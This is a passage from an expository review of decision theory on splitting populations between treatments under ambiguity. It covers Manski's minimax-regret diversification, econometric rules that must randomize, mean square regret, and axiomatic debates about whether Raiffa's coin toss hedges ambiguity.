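Manski (2009), in *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, extends the case for splitting to a large class of problems with nonlinear welfare, treatments that interact, learning over time and noncooperative behaviour. The lecture's treatment of fixed costs shows when the case fails. Suppose that using two treatments costs an amount C in every state, perhaps because clinics must stock both drugs and train staff for both. The cost raises regret equally in all states, so it does not change the best share. But the planner now compares ab/(a + b) + C with the regret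 of the better single treatment. If b is the smaller of the two regrets, splitting is worthwhile only when

C < b²/(a + b)

In the running example, the limit is 0.09/0.7, or about 0.129. If a is ten times b, the limit is b/11, so even a small cost would make uniform treatment better. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, accordingly limits his claim that the planner always splits to cases without large fixed costs or moral objections to unequal treatment.

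Interactions between people can make a split desirable even when the planner knows everything. Suppose an epidemic would reduce a town's welfare by 100 units, and vaccinating the whole town would reduce it by 40. If the vaccine works, each percentage point of coverage prevents 2 units of damage until coverage reaches half the town, at which point the outbreak stops. A fully informed planner would vaccinate half the town if the vaccine works and nobody if it does not. If the planner vaccinates a share δ of at most one half, regret is 80 − 160δ if the vaccine works and 40δ if it does not. A minimax-regret planner facing this ambiguity therefore vaccinates 40% of the town, with a worst-case regret of 16. The formula a/(a + b) would not give this answer, because the best option in one state is itself a split.

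Some interactions make it impossible to divide a population between treatments. A government could set different carbon rules for different firms, as Manski notes, but all of the emissions enter the same atmosphere, so the government cannot expose half of the population to one climate and half to another.

### Splitting one cohort after another

A planner who treats new patients every year can learn from the earlier ones. Manski proposes that she apply the minimax-regret rule to each new cohort, using the bounds supported by the evidence at that time. He calls this the *adaptive minimax-regret* criterion.

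His example is a school district that could add a summer programme to its middle-school curriculum. The outcome is the number of high-school grades a student completes in four years. The district knows that the average is 2.7 under the existing curriculum. With the programme it could be anything from 0 to 4, so the planner assigns (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5%, of the first cohort to the programme. After a year, 90% of the students who had the programme have completed a grade. Everyone who had the programme could fail all three remaining years or pass all three, so the average must lie between 0.9 and 3.9. The planner recalculates the share using these new bounds.

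| Cohort | Possible average with the programme | Share given the programme | Average grades completed by the cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 to 4 | 32.5% | 2.83 |
| After 1 year | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% | 2.86 |
| After 2 years | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% | 2.90 |
| After 3 years | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% | 2.98 |
| After 4 years | 3.1 | 100% | 3.10 |

The programme raises the average by 0.4, but the district does not know this at the start. The worst case for the programme is zero grades, so a maximin planner would keep every cohort on the existing curriculum and never learn the programme's effect.

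Manski stresses that no cohort makes a sacrifice for later ones, since each gets the allocation that minimizes its own worst-case regret. The 2008 paper adds that the rule maximizes learning over time. This holds because he assumes cohorts so large that sampling error disappears, which makes any positive share equally informative. In a small district, 40 students on the programme would be more informative than four.

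Learning which treatment works does not always require splitting the population. In a two-wave version of x-pox, the agency gives each treatment to half of the early cases, sees which half survives and saves everyone in the second wave. Manski counts this information as a further argument for splitting. But the agency would learn just as much by giving A to all the early cases, because their survival or death would show which treatment works. The advantage of splitting in this example is that it guarantees the survival of half the first wave, which uniform treatment cannot do. Learning is a stronger reason to split when both treatments are poorly understood and the results of one reveal nothing about the other.

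Social interactions also weaken it. A programme that helps students when a third of them have it may help them less when all of them do, for instance if they compete for the same college places. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* cites social interactions as a reason a full-scale programme can have different outcomes from a small experiment.

The adaptive rule would put far more people on a new treatment than ordinary trials do. Manski notes that a trial for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically gives a new drug to two or three thousand people, when hundreds of thousands or millions might eventually take it. Trials also tend to recruit volunteers and to be short, so researchers may measure cholesterol when they care about heart attacks. Under the adaptive rule, the planner draws people at random from the whole population and follows the outcome that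 matters. She adjusts the share of people who receive the new treatment as the bounds change, with no fixed point at which the treatment passes or fails.

Manski has suggested that the FDA work in a similar way. At present it either approves a drug for general sale or refuses it. His 2005 paper proposes limiting sales of each new drug and raising the limit as the evidence improves, and he returned to the idea in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (2007). In 2019 he and Rachel Cassidy applied adaptive diversification to tuberculosis. Doctors had a faster and more accurate test for the disease, Xpert, but later trials had found no effect on illness or deaths. According to the CeMMAP slides, they assume that treating one patient does not affect transmission to others. This is a strong assumption for an infectious disease, and it excludes interactions between patients that would complicate dividing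 the population.

### Three or more treatments

A planner with two treatments always splits the population under ambiguity when splitting adds no cost, but a planner with three may not. In a simple example from Manski's 2005 paper, a third treatment, C, has the same average outcome in every state as the best split between A and B, so giving everyone C does exactly as well as the split. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments*, solved the problem for any finite number of treatments and found that the rule may assign everyone the same treatment even when no treatment is dominated.

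Giving everyone the same treatment can have strictly lower worst-case regret than any split. Suppose treatment A is known to cure 60% of patients, while B is untested and its cure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. If these are the only treatments, the planner minimizes her worst-case regret, at 0.24, by giving B to 40% of patients. Now suppose there is also an untested treatment C, whose cure rate could be anything from 0% to 100% whatever B's is. Giving everyone A has a worst-case regret of 0.4, and moving any patients to B or C raises it. B might cure everyone and C nobody, or the reverse. Averaged over these two states, each patient moved has a 50% chance of a cure instead of 60%, so regret exceeds 0.4 in at least one of them.

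An earlier proof required exactly this tie between worst states. If C could cure at most 95% of patients, the tie would break, and she would give B to 5% of patients and C to none. That is still far below the 40% that B received when it was the only new treatment.

If the planner reapplies the rule each year to the same three treatments, she always gives everyone A and never learns about B or C. Manski's guarantee that a new treatment gets a trial holds only when there is one new treatment. A planner with two untested treatments would need a separate reason to experiment, such as giving weight to the welfare of later cohorts.

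### Equal chances and equal treatment

A planner who diversifies gives different treatments to people she cannot tell apart. Many people would object that this violates the principle of equal treatment of equals. Manski replies that equal treatment can mean giving everyone the same probability of each treatment (ex ante) or actually giving everyone the same treatment (ex post). A planner who allocates x-pox treatments by lot treats people equally ex ante but unequally ex post.

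He offers several precedents for accepting equal chances. The United States has used lotteries for the Vietnam draft and for residence permits, and it selects people at random for jury service, tax audits and drug tests. Doctors assign patients at random in clinical trials when they have no adequate grounds for thinking one treatment better, a condition called *clinical equipoise*. American states also adopt different laws, and Justice Louis Brandeis praised this in 1932 as a way for one state to experiment without risk to the rest.

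The precedents give Manski's proposal only limited support, as he partly concedes. He acknowledges that democracies ordinarily want equal treatment ex post, so that people with the same income, deductions and exemptions pay the same federal tax. He also grants that the lotteries and random checks did not arise from ambiguity about what works. A draft lottery distributes a burden that only some people need to bear, whereas the health agency could give everyone the same drug. Clinical trials are closer to what he proposes, but their participants volunteer, while a planner who draws people from the whole population would assign treatments to some who never agreed to take part.

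A lottery can also give everyone the same chance of survival but a lower one than they could have had. In the version of x-pox with probabilities, a person who receives B survives with probability 0.7. The logarithmic planner's 70:30 lottery gives everyone a survival probability of only 0.58, so before the draw, every member of the population would prefer that everyone receive B. The planner can answer that she values the survival of the community above the sum of its members' chances, but then she is not justifying her lottery by fairness to individuals. Under real ambiguity the complaint is weaker, because nobody has a probability they could use to show that the lottery makes them worse off.

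Manski sees political advantages in splitting. People who disagree about which treatment is better may find it easier to bargain over a percentage than to choose one treatment. They also need to agree only on which states are possible, not on how probable each one is. Savage had defended minimax for groups on similar grounds. Manski suggests that letting people trade their assigned treatments, as draftees in the American Civil War could hire substitutes, might make the policy more acceptable. He leaves the effects on welfare to future research. With x-pox at 0.3 and 0.7, everyone assigned A would want to buy B, and those with the most money would have the best chance of surviving.

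A planner can include the objection in her welfare function by subtracting a fixed amount whenever she treats like people differently. The condition for a fixed cost then applies, and in the running example she stops splitting the population once that amount exceeds 0.129. This suits someone who regards equal treatment as one good among others, but not someone who regards it as a right and would not trade it for any gain in welfare. Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, still describes equal treatment as a possible social preference, and he has accepted that a society may insist on the same treatment for everyone and give up the benefits of diversification.

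## Econometric theory with sample data: rules that must randomize

Manski assumed very large samples, so his planner knew her bounds exactly. A planner with one ordinary trial has an estimate that depends on which patients took part. She therefore needs a *decision rule*, which specifies the share of the population to treat for each possible estimate. A simple example is a *threshold rule*, under which she treats everyone if the estimate reaches a fixed cutoff and no one otherwise.

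Regret now depends on the sample as well as the state, so econometricians average it over the samples that could arise in each state. Let u be the true effect of the new treatment relative to the existing one. If u is positive, expected regret is u × (1 − expected share given the new treatment). If u is negative, expected regret is |u| × expected share given the new treatment.

In this field, a rule is *randomized* if it ever assigns a share strictly between 0 and 1. The term covers both a planner splitting her population and a doctor tossing a coin.

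### When more data would not reveal the sign

Suppose a trial's estimate Y follows a normal distribution around μ, the effect in the trial's own population, with standard error σ. The planner wants to treat a different population, where the effect u may differ from μ by up to k. If k is zero, a large enough trial would reveal whether u is positive, and treating whenever Y is above zero minimizes worst-case regret. If k is positive and μ lies between −k and k, no trial of this kind, however large, can reveal whether u is positive.

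Stoye showed in 2012 that the threshold remains optimal as long as k is at most σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* reports that for larger k, infinitely many rules are optimal, and every optimal rule within a large class of regular rules is randomized.

No rule can have worst-case regret below k/2. If μ is 0, u may be k or −k, and the estimates have the same distribution in both cases. Any rule therefore treats the same expected share e in both, with regret k(1 − e) in one and ke in the other. The larger of these is at least k/2.

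A threshold at zero has regret of exactly k/2 in these two states. Now let μ fall slightly below zero, to −m, while u is as high as it can be, at k − m. The planner has a little less to lose, but she is more likely to get a negative estimate and treat no one. Her expected regret is roughly

(k − m) × (1/2 + 0.4m/σ)

For small m, this exceeds k/2 when k is greater than 1.25σ. The threshold rule then responds too sharply to the estimate, and a more gradual rule can keep worst-case regret at k/2.

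A larger trial can therefore lead the planner to start splitting the population. If k is 2 and σ is 2, she treats everyone after any positive estimate. If she enrols four times as many patients, σ falls to 1, the limit falls to 1.25, and she has to split the population for some estimates.

Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, extended Stoye's result to problems with many estimates and many unknown quantities, provided the set of possible states is convex and symmetric around zero. As *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) explains, Yata starts with the states on a single line through zero. The best rule for that line is a threshold if the data are informative about where on the line the true state lies. Otherwise, the best rule gives each policy an even chance. The full solution depends on the data only through one weighted sum of the estimates.

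Yata applied the method to a school-building programme in Burkina Faso. The government had scored 293 villages and built schools in the 132 with the highest scores. Yata asked whether it should also build them in the top 20% of the remaining villages. Enrolment data near the cutoff give only bounds on the schools' effect farther from it. For a plausible range of assumptions about how quickly the effect could change with the score, the minimax-regret rule implies that the extension would not be cost-effective.

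### What admissibility and maximin leave undecided

Instead of using minimax regret, a planner might try discarding rules that are clearly bad. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule yields at least as much expected welfare in every state and more in some state. When k is zero, only threshold rules are admissible, so this criterion eliminates every rule that splits the population.

In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove that every decision rule is admissible if the estimates are normally distributed and the effect could be positive or negative throughout some range of μ. Admissibility therefore doesn't rule out even a rule that adopts a policy only after very negative estimates.

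To see why, suppose a new rule were better than an old one in this sense. For any μ in that range, the new rule must treat at least as large an expected share as the old one, because u may be positive, and no larger a share, because u may be negative. The two rules therefore treat the same expected share for every μ in the range. With normally distributed estimates, that is possible only if they are the same rule.

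The last step can fail with other kinds of sampling error. If k is 1 and the error never exceeds 1, an estimate above 2 proves that the effect is positive. A planner who always treats half the population would do better to treat everyone after such an estimate.

Maximin can be too decisive. If the existing policy's welfare is known and the new policy might be harmful, a maximin planner keeps the existing policy whatever the data show. But if both policies could be arbitrarily bad, every rule is typically maximin-optimal.

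### Two optimal rules for the same estimate

Montiel Olea and colleagues work through the case of a policymaker whose country has not tried a policy that other countries have tested. She assumes that similar countries respond similarly. If two countries differ by some distance on a measured characteristic, the policy's effects differ by at most C times that distance. Let x₀ be her own country's characteristic, x₁ that of the most similar tested country, Y₁ the estimate from that country and σ₁ its standard error. Then k is C‖x₁ − x₀‖, and the threshold stops being optimal when

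C‖x₁ − x₀‖ > √(π/2) · σ₁

Two explicit rules are optimal above this limit. Stoye found one of them and Yata generalized it. It treats the share

δ = Φ(Y₁/σ̃), where σ̃ = √(2k²/π − σ₁²)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Since this share is never 0 or 1, the rule splits the population whatever the estimate is.

The other rule, which Montiel Olea and colleagues introduced, rises in a straight line:

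δ = (Y₁ + ρ*)/(2ρ*) when Y₁ is between −ρ* and ρ*

It treats no one below that range and everyone above it. The number ρ* is the positive solution of

ρ* = k[1 − 2Φ(−ρ*/σ₁)]

(The paper's proposition on this example omits the minus sign inside Φ. The right-hand side would then be negative for any positive ρ*, so no solution could exist. The general proof and a later application have the correct sign.)

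The paper's numerical example, based on an earlier empirical study, sets C at 2.5, the distance at 7.5 and σ₁ at 3.9. These values give a k of 18.75, far above the limit of 4.89. Solving the equations gives a ρ* of almost exactly 18.75 and a σ̃ of about 14.44.

| Estimate from the nearest country | Threshold at zero | Straight-line rule | Stoye's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0% | 23% | 24% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 64% |
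| 10 | 100% | 77% | 76% |
| 18 | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Both optimal rules have a worst-case regret of k/2, or about 9.4, compared with about 12.5 for the threshold rule. But at an estimate of 18, one optimal rule leaves 2% of the population untreated and the other leaves 11%. Any weighted average of the two is also optimal, so there are infinitely many optimal rules.

These rules can differ because their worst case occurs when μ is 0. For other values of μ, a rule only has to keep regret below 9.4. If μ is 18, the largest expected regret is about 1.9 under the straight-line rule and 4.2 under Stoye's. In this example, the straight-line rule has lower regret at every value of μ except 0, where they tie. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that this holds for a large range of values of k and σ₁, but not all. A planner who cares only about the overall worst case has no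 reason to prefer either rule, but hardly anyone would be indifferent after seeing this comparison.

Both rules produce the same expected regret as comparing the estimate with a randomly drawn cutoff. For the straight-line rule, every cutoff between −ρ* and ρ* is equally likely. For Stoye's rule, the cutoff is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ̃, chosen so that the combined standard deviation of the cutoff and the sampling error is k√(2/π), or 14.96 in the example. The sampling error has a standard deviation of 3.9, and deliberate randomization supplies the remaining variation. If the sampling error alone had a standard deviation of 14.96 or more, the threshold rule would be optimal and the planner would not need to randomize.

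As σ₁ shrinks towards zero, the straight-line rule approaches the share (μ + k)/(2k) given by Manski's formula for known bounds, but Stoye's rule does not. With μ known to be 18, Stoye's rule would still treat 89%, compared with 98% under Manski's formula. Montiel Olea and colleagues do not count this as a defect in itself, because whether the rule and the formula should agree depends on how one defines the limiting problem.

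Both rules also use only the estimate from the nearest country. The numerical example includes a second country that is only slightly farther away, at a distance of 7.9, and has a smaller standard error of 2.4. Suppose the estimates are 18 from the nearest country and −19 from the second. Taken at face value, they imply an effect between −0.75 and 0.75 in the policymaker's own country, which would suggest an even split. The straight-line rule still treats 98%. The resulting loss could be at most 0.75 per person, too little to affect a worst case of 9.4. Below the switching limit, the optimal threshold rule can use a weighted sum of several countries' estimates, with less weight on distant and imprecise ones.

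### Which rules have to randomize

The paper's abstract states that all the optimal rules sometimes randomize, but its theorem covers only certain classes of rule. The theorem also assumes that Yata's conditions hold and that the bounds are wide relative to sampling error.

| Class of rules | Can a rule in this class be optimal without randomizing? |
|---|---|
| Rules that use only Yata's weighted sum of the estimates and never treat fewer people when it rises | No |
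| Threshold rules that use any weighted sum of the estimates | No, if the upper bound on the effect is differentiable in μ at zero |
| All rules | Yes, at least approximately |

The last row allows for rules that use the data as a source of randomness. For example, a planner could treat everyone or no one depending on the sixth decimal place of the estimate, which is practically unrelated to the treatment's effect. The rule assigns only shares of 0 and 1, but its expected regret can come very close to that of a randomized rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider such rules unattractive and unnatural, since a slightly higher estimate could switch the whole population from treated to untreated. Banning explicit randomization would therefore achieve little unless the ban also covered such rules.

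### A rule for planners who dislike randomizing

Policymakers may object to splitting a population because it is inconvenient or because it treats similar people differently. The straight-line rule partly meets this objection. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that it splits the population over a narrower range of estimates than any other optimal rule that uses Yata's weighted sum, treats positive and negative values symmetrically and changes fastest around zero. They call it the *least-randomizing* rule.

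The planner can estimate the bounds on u as Y₁ − k and Y₁ + k. Since ρ* is always smaller than k, under this rule she splits the population only if the estimated bounds include both positive and negative effects. In a model of this type, Qiu and Stoye find that the same straight-line form maximizes the range of estimates for which the planner can ignore uncertainty about the model, again within a large class of optimal rules.

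The narrowest range can still be wide, running from −18.75 to 18.75 in the numerical example. If μ is 10, the planner will split the population in about 99% of samples. At an estimate of 18, she would have to run both policies to withhold the new one from 2% of people, which is hard to justify if doing so has any fixed cost. The rule suits a planner who puts worst-case regret first and uses convenience only to break ties, which is how the paper justifies it. The paper also shows that, under some conditions, the rule remains optimal within a restricted class when every split incurs the same penalty.

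A policymaker who refuses to split can still use a threshold rule. In the example, the best threshold rule based on a weighted sum of the estimates uses only the nearest country's estimate, with a threshold at zero. Avoiding splits this way raises worst-case regret from 9.4 to 12.5.

The least-randomizing rule also shows how much hidden confounding a planner can tolerate before she has to hedge. Suppose an estimate is one standard error above zero, and confounding could have shifted it by up to k. The estimated bounds include zero, leaving the sign uncertain, once k exceeds one standard error, but the least-randomizing rule treats everyone until k reaches about 1.46 standard errors. For an estimate three standard errors above zero, the two thresholds are almost the same, at 3 and 3.01 standard errors.

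### Squared regret: why a split can beat a coin

When k is small, a planner using the threshold treats everyone if the estimate is barely above zero and no one if it is barely below. A small difference in the sample therefore determines whether her regret is zero or the whole effect. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, object to this sensitivity. They propose minimizing the largest *mean square regret*, which is the expected value of squared regret. Squaring gives more weight to large shortfalls, so a rule whose regret varies widely between samples does worse than one with the same average regret but less variation.

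The optimal rule then splits the population even when k is zero and a large trial would reveal the best treatment. If t is the estimate divided by its standard error, the share treated is

δ = exp(2.46t)/[1 + exp(2.46t)]

The planner treats 56% of people when t is 0.1, 92% when it is 1 and 99% when it is 2. Kitagawa and colleagues interpret the share treated as the strength of the evidence for the treatment.

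The formula is the posterior probability p that the effect is positive, under the least favourable prior, which puts equal probability on effects of 1.23σ and −1.23σ. Expected squared regret is proportional to p(1 − δ)² + (1 − p)δ², which is smallest at δ = p. So a Bayesian who minimizes expected squared regret also splits the population, although a Bayesian with linear welfare never needs to.

*Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2023) extends the result to positive values of k. The formula is the same except that a smaller number replaces 1.23. As k grows relative to σ, that number falls towards zero and the share treated moves towards one half. The optimal rule always splits, so there is no switching limit. With the k and σ₁ of the country example, if the planner uses only the nearest country's estimate, the number is about 0.21, and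 the planner treats 87% of people when that estimate is 18.

When regret is squared, splitting a population is also no longer equivalent to tossing one coin for all of it. In the running example, where A yields 0.5 and B yields between 0.2 and 0.9, the largest regret is 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, or 0.16 and 0.09 when squared.

| Method | Share or probability of B | Worst-case expected squared regret |
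|---|---|---|
| B for everyone | 1 | 0.09 |
| One coin for the whole population | 0.64 | 0.058 |
| Fixed split | 4/7 | 0.029 |

With a fixed split, regret is 0.171 at both extreme yields, and its square is 0.029. If a single coin toss assigns everyone to A or B, regret at a yield of 0.9 is either 0 or 0.4, so expected squared regret is 0.16 times the probability of choosing A. At a yield of 0.2, it is 0.09 times the probability of choosing B. The two are equal when the probability of choosing B is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. This is the best probability for the coin toss, and it gives a lower worst-case expected squared regret than choosing B alone, but about twice that of the split.

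Kitagawa and colleagues find the same difference when the estimates contain no information about the effect. A planner who minimizes expected regret may then use the estimates to randomize her decision, as long as she treats half the population on average. A planner who minimizes mean square regret must treat exactly half, whatever the estimates are.

Their results apply to a planner who can divide a large population. A doctor with one patient cannot reduce the variation in his regret by choosing a fraction to treat. His expected squared regret, like his expected regret, is linear in the probability of treatment, and when k is zero his best rule is again a plain threshold. The 92% in the formula is therefore a recommendation to treat 92 of every 100 patients, and it gives this doctor no reason to randomize.

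### Planning before or after the data arrive

So far, the planner has chosen a complete rule before seeing her estimate. She could instead wait for the estimate and choose only the share for that estimate. A Bayesian with one prior would do the same thing either way. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two approaches can differ for a planner with a set of priors.

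In the paper's simplest example, the planner believes that μ is equally likely to be some number m or −m. She has no probabilities for where u lies within k of μ, so she considers every prior that fits these beliefs. If she plans before seeing the data, she chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case expected regret over those priors. If she decides after seeing the data, she updates every prior and then chooses the share with the smallest worst-case expected regret. The paper calls these methods ex ante and ex post, referring to the arrival of data and not to the result of a coin toss.

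Let m and σ both be 1. The planner treats the following shares after a positive estimate and the remainder after a negative one.

| Uncertainty about the target population | Planned before seeing data | Chosen after seeing data |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1.2 | 100% | 92% |
| k = 2 | 87% | 75% |

The 87% comes from one of infinitely many optimal plans. In the row for k = 1.2, she randomizes only if she waits for the data. The reverse might seem more natural, since a Bayesian who has seen the data has no need to randomize.

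Sampling error explains the difference. When k is 2, every optimal plan treats 75% of people on average if μ is 1, and 25% if μ is −1. The estimate has a 16% chance of having the wrong sign, which provides part of the mixing. The planner therefore treats 87% after a positive estimate and 13% after a negative one, which averages 75% if μ is 1. Once she has the estimate, it no longer varies, so she must do all the mixing herself. When k is 1.2, the corresponding average would be 92%, but a threshold at zero treats only 84% on average if μ is 1. Sampling error already mixes the treatments more than she would like, so her plan adds none.

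If the planner may treat any share, the two methods agree only when m is at least k, in which case knowing μ would show which treatment is at least as good. The methods can still disagree when fractional shares are excluded. With k = 2, a planner who decides afterwards uses a cutoff of zero, while the best cutoffs on the estimate for a planner who decides in advance are 0.33 and −0.33. These exact results depend on the two-point belief about μ, but Aradillas Fernández and colleagues expect the pattern to hold more widely.

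They also describe both methods as games against nature. If the planner plans in advance, nature chooses a prior before the data appear. If she decides after the data appear, nature sees the data before choosing. In both games nature chooses before learning the result of any random draw by the planner, so randomizing can still lower her worst-case regret.

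## Axiomatic theory: whether a coin toss still hedges once it has landed

A doctor who tosses a coin to treat one patient has to assume that nature's choice does not depend on the result, and she needs a reason to follow the result once she sees it. Neither problem arises for a planner who splits a population between treatments, because the split requires no random draw. Economists have debated both problems since 1961, when Raiffa used a coin toss to argue against ambiguity aversion.

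### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa was answering Ellsberg, who had described two urns that each hold 100 red and black balls. One holds exactly 50 of each colour, and the bettor doesn't know the mix in the other. She wins 1 if she bets on the colour that is drawn, and 0 otherwise. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but strictly prefer the known urn. No probability of red can explain this, because red and black in the unknown urn would both need a probability below one half. Economists call this preference *ambiguity aversion*.

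As in the earlier example with black and white balls, Raiffa's bettor tosses a fair coin to choose her colour, red for heads and black for tails. Her chance of winning is one half whatever the unknown urn holds, so she has no reason to pay extra to bet on the known urn.

To put this in terms of regret, let each possible mix in the unknown urn be a state. The best bet in each state is on the more common colour.

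| Regret | Urn all red | Urn half red | Urn all black | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bet on black | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin, before the toss | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The toss halves her worst-case expected regret. After the coin lands, she holds one of the two bets in the table, and her largest possible regret is 1 again.

In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) strengthen the argument by lowering the known chance of winning to 49%. Betting on the colour picked by Raiffa's coin then wins more often than the known bet, whatever the unknown urn holds. Without a coin, a bettor who follows minimax regret takes the 49% bet, because its largest regret is 0.51, while the largest regret from betting on either colour is 1.

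According to Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, Raiffa's argument has three gaps. First, it assumes the bettor may choose the colour, whereas Ellsberg's questions fixed the colour before she compared the urns. An experimenter can easily close that gap by letting her choose. Second, the argument assumes she believes the coin removes the uncertainty. Third, it assumes she will bet on the colour the coin selects.

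### When the state is settled, and what the agent judges

People often confuse two questions: whether the toss comes before or after the state is determined, and whether the agent evaluates the toss as a whole or the action it selects.

Suppose the bettor has promised to follow the coin, and someone draws a ball and shows it to her before the toss. She sees that it is red and has an even chance of winning, since the coin has yet to decide her bet. She never holds a bet on a named colour without knowing the ball's colour. If the coin is tossed first and lands tails, she holds a bet on black and knows no more about the urn than before. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, calls a toss before the state is realized "ex-ante randomization" and a toss afterwards "ex-post randomization". His terms refer to when the coin is tossed, while ex ante and ex post evaluation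 refer to what the agent judges.

The order of the toss and the draw does not determine how she evaluates the bet. If the coin is tossed first, she can still work out her chances for each colour, as Raiffa did. If the ball is drawn first but hidden, the toss leaves her with a bet on a ball she has not seen, and she can judge that bet by itself. Drawing the ball first does guarantee that nobody can change it in response to the coin.

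Neither order limits what she can actually lose. Even if she sees the ball first, the coin selects the wrong colour half the time, and her shortfall is then 1. If she could diversify by putting half her stake on each colour, her shortfall would always be one half.

The two evaluations also average in a different order. Let ρ(a) be the probability that the draw selects action a.

Judging the draw: max over s of [sum over a of ρ(a) × R(a, s)]

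Judging the actions drawn: sum over a of ρ(a) × [max over s of R(a, s)]

The first figure never exceeds the second, because it is calculated using the same state for every action, while the second uses each action's own worst state. The second figure is an average of the actions' largest regrets, so no mixture can bring it below the largest regret of the best pure action. Randomization can therefore lower worst-case regret only for someone who evaluates the mixture before the action is drawn.

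### The reversal-of-order assumption

Most theories of ambiguity use a framework that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. An option in this framework assigns a lottery with known probabilities to each state, and the lottery runs after the state has occurred. Under their *reversal-of-order* axiom, the agent is indifferent between drawing an option at random before the state occurs and making the same draw afterwards, within each state. Raiffa's toss is then worth the same as a bet on the known urn.

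Many later papers do not state the axiom because their notation already contains it. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) point out in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* that the usual version of the framework, due to Peter Fishburn and Schmeidler, represents both draws by the same mathematical object. Battigalli and colleagues start from draws over actions and state that reaching that version requires the agent to be indifferent between any two actions that give the same chances of each consequence in every state.

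The axiom makes no difference to a Bayesian, because averaging over the coin toss and then over the states gives the same number as averaging in the opposite order. It matters to anyone who takes a worst case, because changing the order of a maximum and an average can change the result.

Saito's 2011 paper shows that the reversal-of-order axiom rules out preferring a plain coin toss to Raiffa's. The plain coin pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails, whatever the ball. Both tosses give an even chance of winning in every state, so the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between them. But an ambiguity-averse person could reasonably prefer the plain coin, because she has a known amount after it lands, whereas after Raiffa's coin lands she has a bet on an urn of unknown composition.

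Saito replaces the axiom with a weaker one. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two draws only if they match state by state and also match after each option is replaced with the sure amount she considers equally good. The two coins match state by state but not after this replacement, so the axiom lets her prefer one to the other.

### Weighting the two evaluations

With this weaker axiom and versions of the standard ones, Saito derives a formula that combines both evaluations. The agent considers a set of priors and values a random draw at

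λ × (worst-case expected utility of the draw) + (1 − λ) × (average of the worst-case utilities of the options drawn)

Saito writes this weight as δ, but δ already stands for the share on B, so this report uses λ. Reversal of order holds only when λ is 1, and then Raiffa is right. When λ is 0, the agent gains nothing by tossing a coin.

In the 2014 paper, Saito interprets the weight λ as the agent's belief that randomizing removes the uncertainty. Since people may randomize in their heads, he does not assume that anyone can observe the draw. He infers λ from how much the agent values having a choice. Suppose she values a bet on red at 0.25, a bet on black at 0.25, and the right to pick the colour later at 0.40. A draw that fully removed the uncertainty would be worth 0.50. Having the choice adds 0.15 of a possible 0.25, so λ is 0.6. If λ were 1, she would pay extra for the known urn only if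 someone else picked the colour.

Saito's theorem is about the lowest expected utility over a set of priors and does not cover regret, so applying the same weights to the two regret figures is only an illustration. In the running example, A's largest regret is 0.4, B's is 0.3, and the best mixture draws B with probability 4/7.

| Weight λ on judging the draw | B for certain | Draw B with probability 4/7 |
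|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.343 |
| 1/4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1/2 | 0.3 | 0.257 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.171 |

The agent randomizes if λ is above one quarter and chooses B if it is below. She might pick a probability strictly between 4/7 and 1 only if λ is exactly one quarter, when she is indifferent among all of them. So a small change in her belief about coins can move her from no randomization to the full minimax-regret mixture.

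If two actions have largest regrets a and b, where b is no larger than a, she switches to randomizing when λ exceeds 1 − b/a. When the two regrets are equal, any positive weight is enough. When a is ten times b, the weight must exceed 0.9, because the draw might leave her with a far worse action and would lower her ex ante regret only slightly.

None of this affects a planner who divides a population. Giving B to 4/7 of her cases is a single action with a maximum regret of 0.171. Because there is no draw to evaluate, the two parts of the formula are equal.

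### How nature settles the state

In Saito's model, the weight is a characteristic of the agent. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, make the value of a coin depend on how the unknown probabilities come about. Their agent believes that nature picks a *scenario*, a set of priors, before she moves and picks one prior from that set afterward. A coin protects her against nature's choice of scenario but not against its later choice of prior.

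Suppose the share of red balls is either between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. A bet on red alone guarantees only a 20% chance of winning. If nature has fixed only the majority colour before the toss, say red, it can still choose the exact share after the coin lands. At worst, a bet on red then wins with probability 60% and a bet on black with probability 20%, an average of 40%.

| What nature settles before the toss | Chance of winning that the coin guarantees |
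|---|---|
| The exact share of red | 50% |
| Only which colour is in the majority | 40% |
| Nothing | 20% |

On this view, a person can sensibly trust a coin toss in one problem and distrust it in another. Whether drug B is strong or weak was settled before the doctor tossed her coin, but a shopkeeper who draws a price at random has less protection if her rival sets his price after seeing hers.

Monet and Vergopoulos reverse the Anscombe–Aumann timing, so that the coin always lands before the state is resolved. Their argument is easiest to see when the table includes the result of the coin toss.

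| Payoff in dollars | Heads, red | Heads, black | Tails, red | Tails, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on red | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Bet on black | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Raiffa's bet | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

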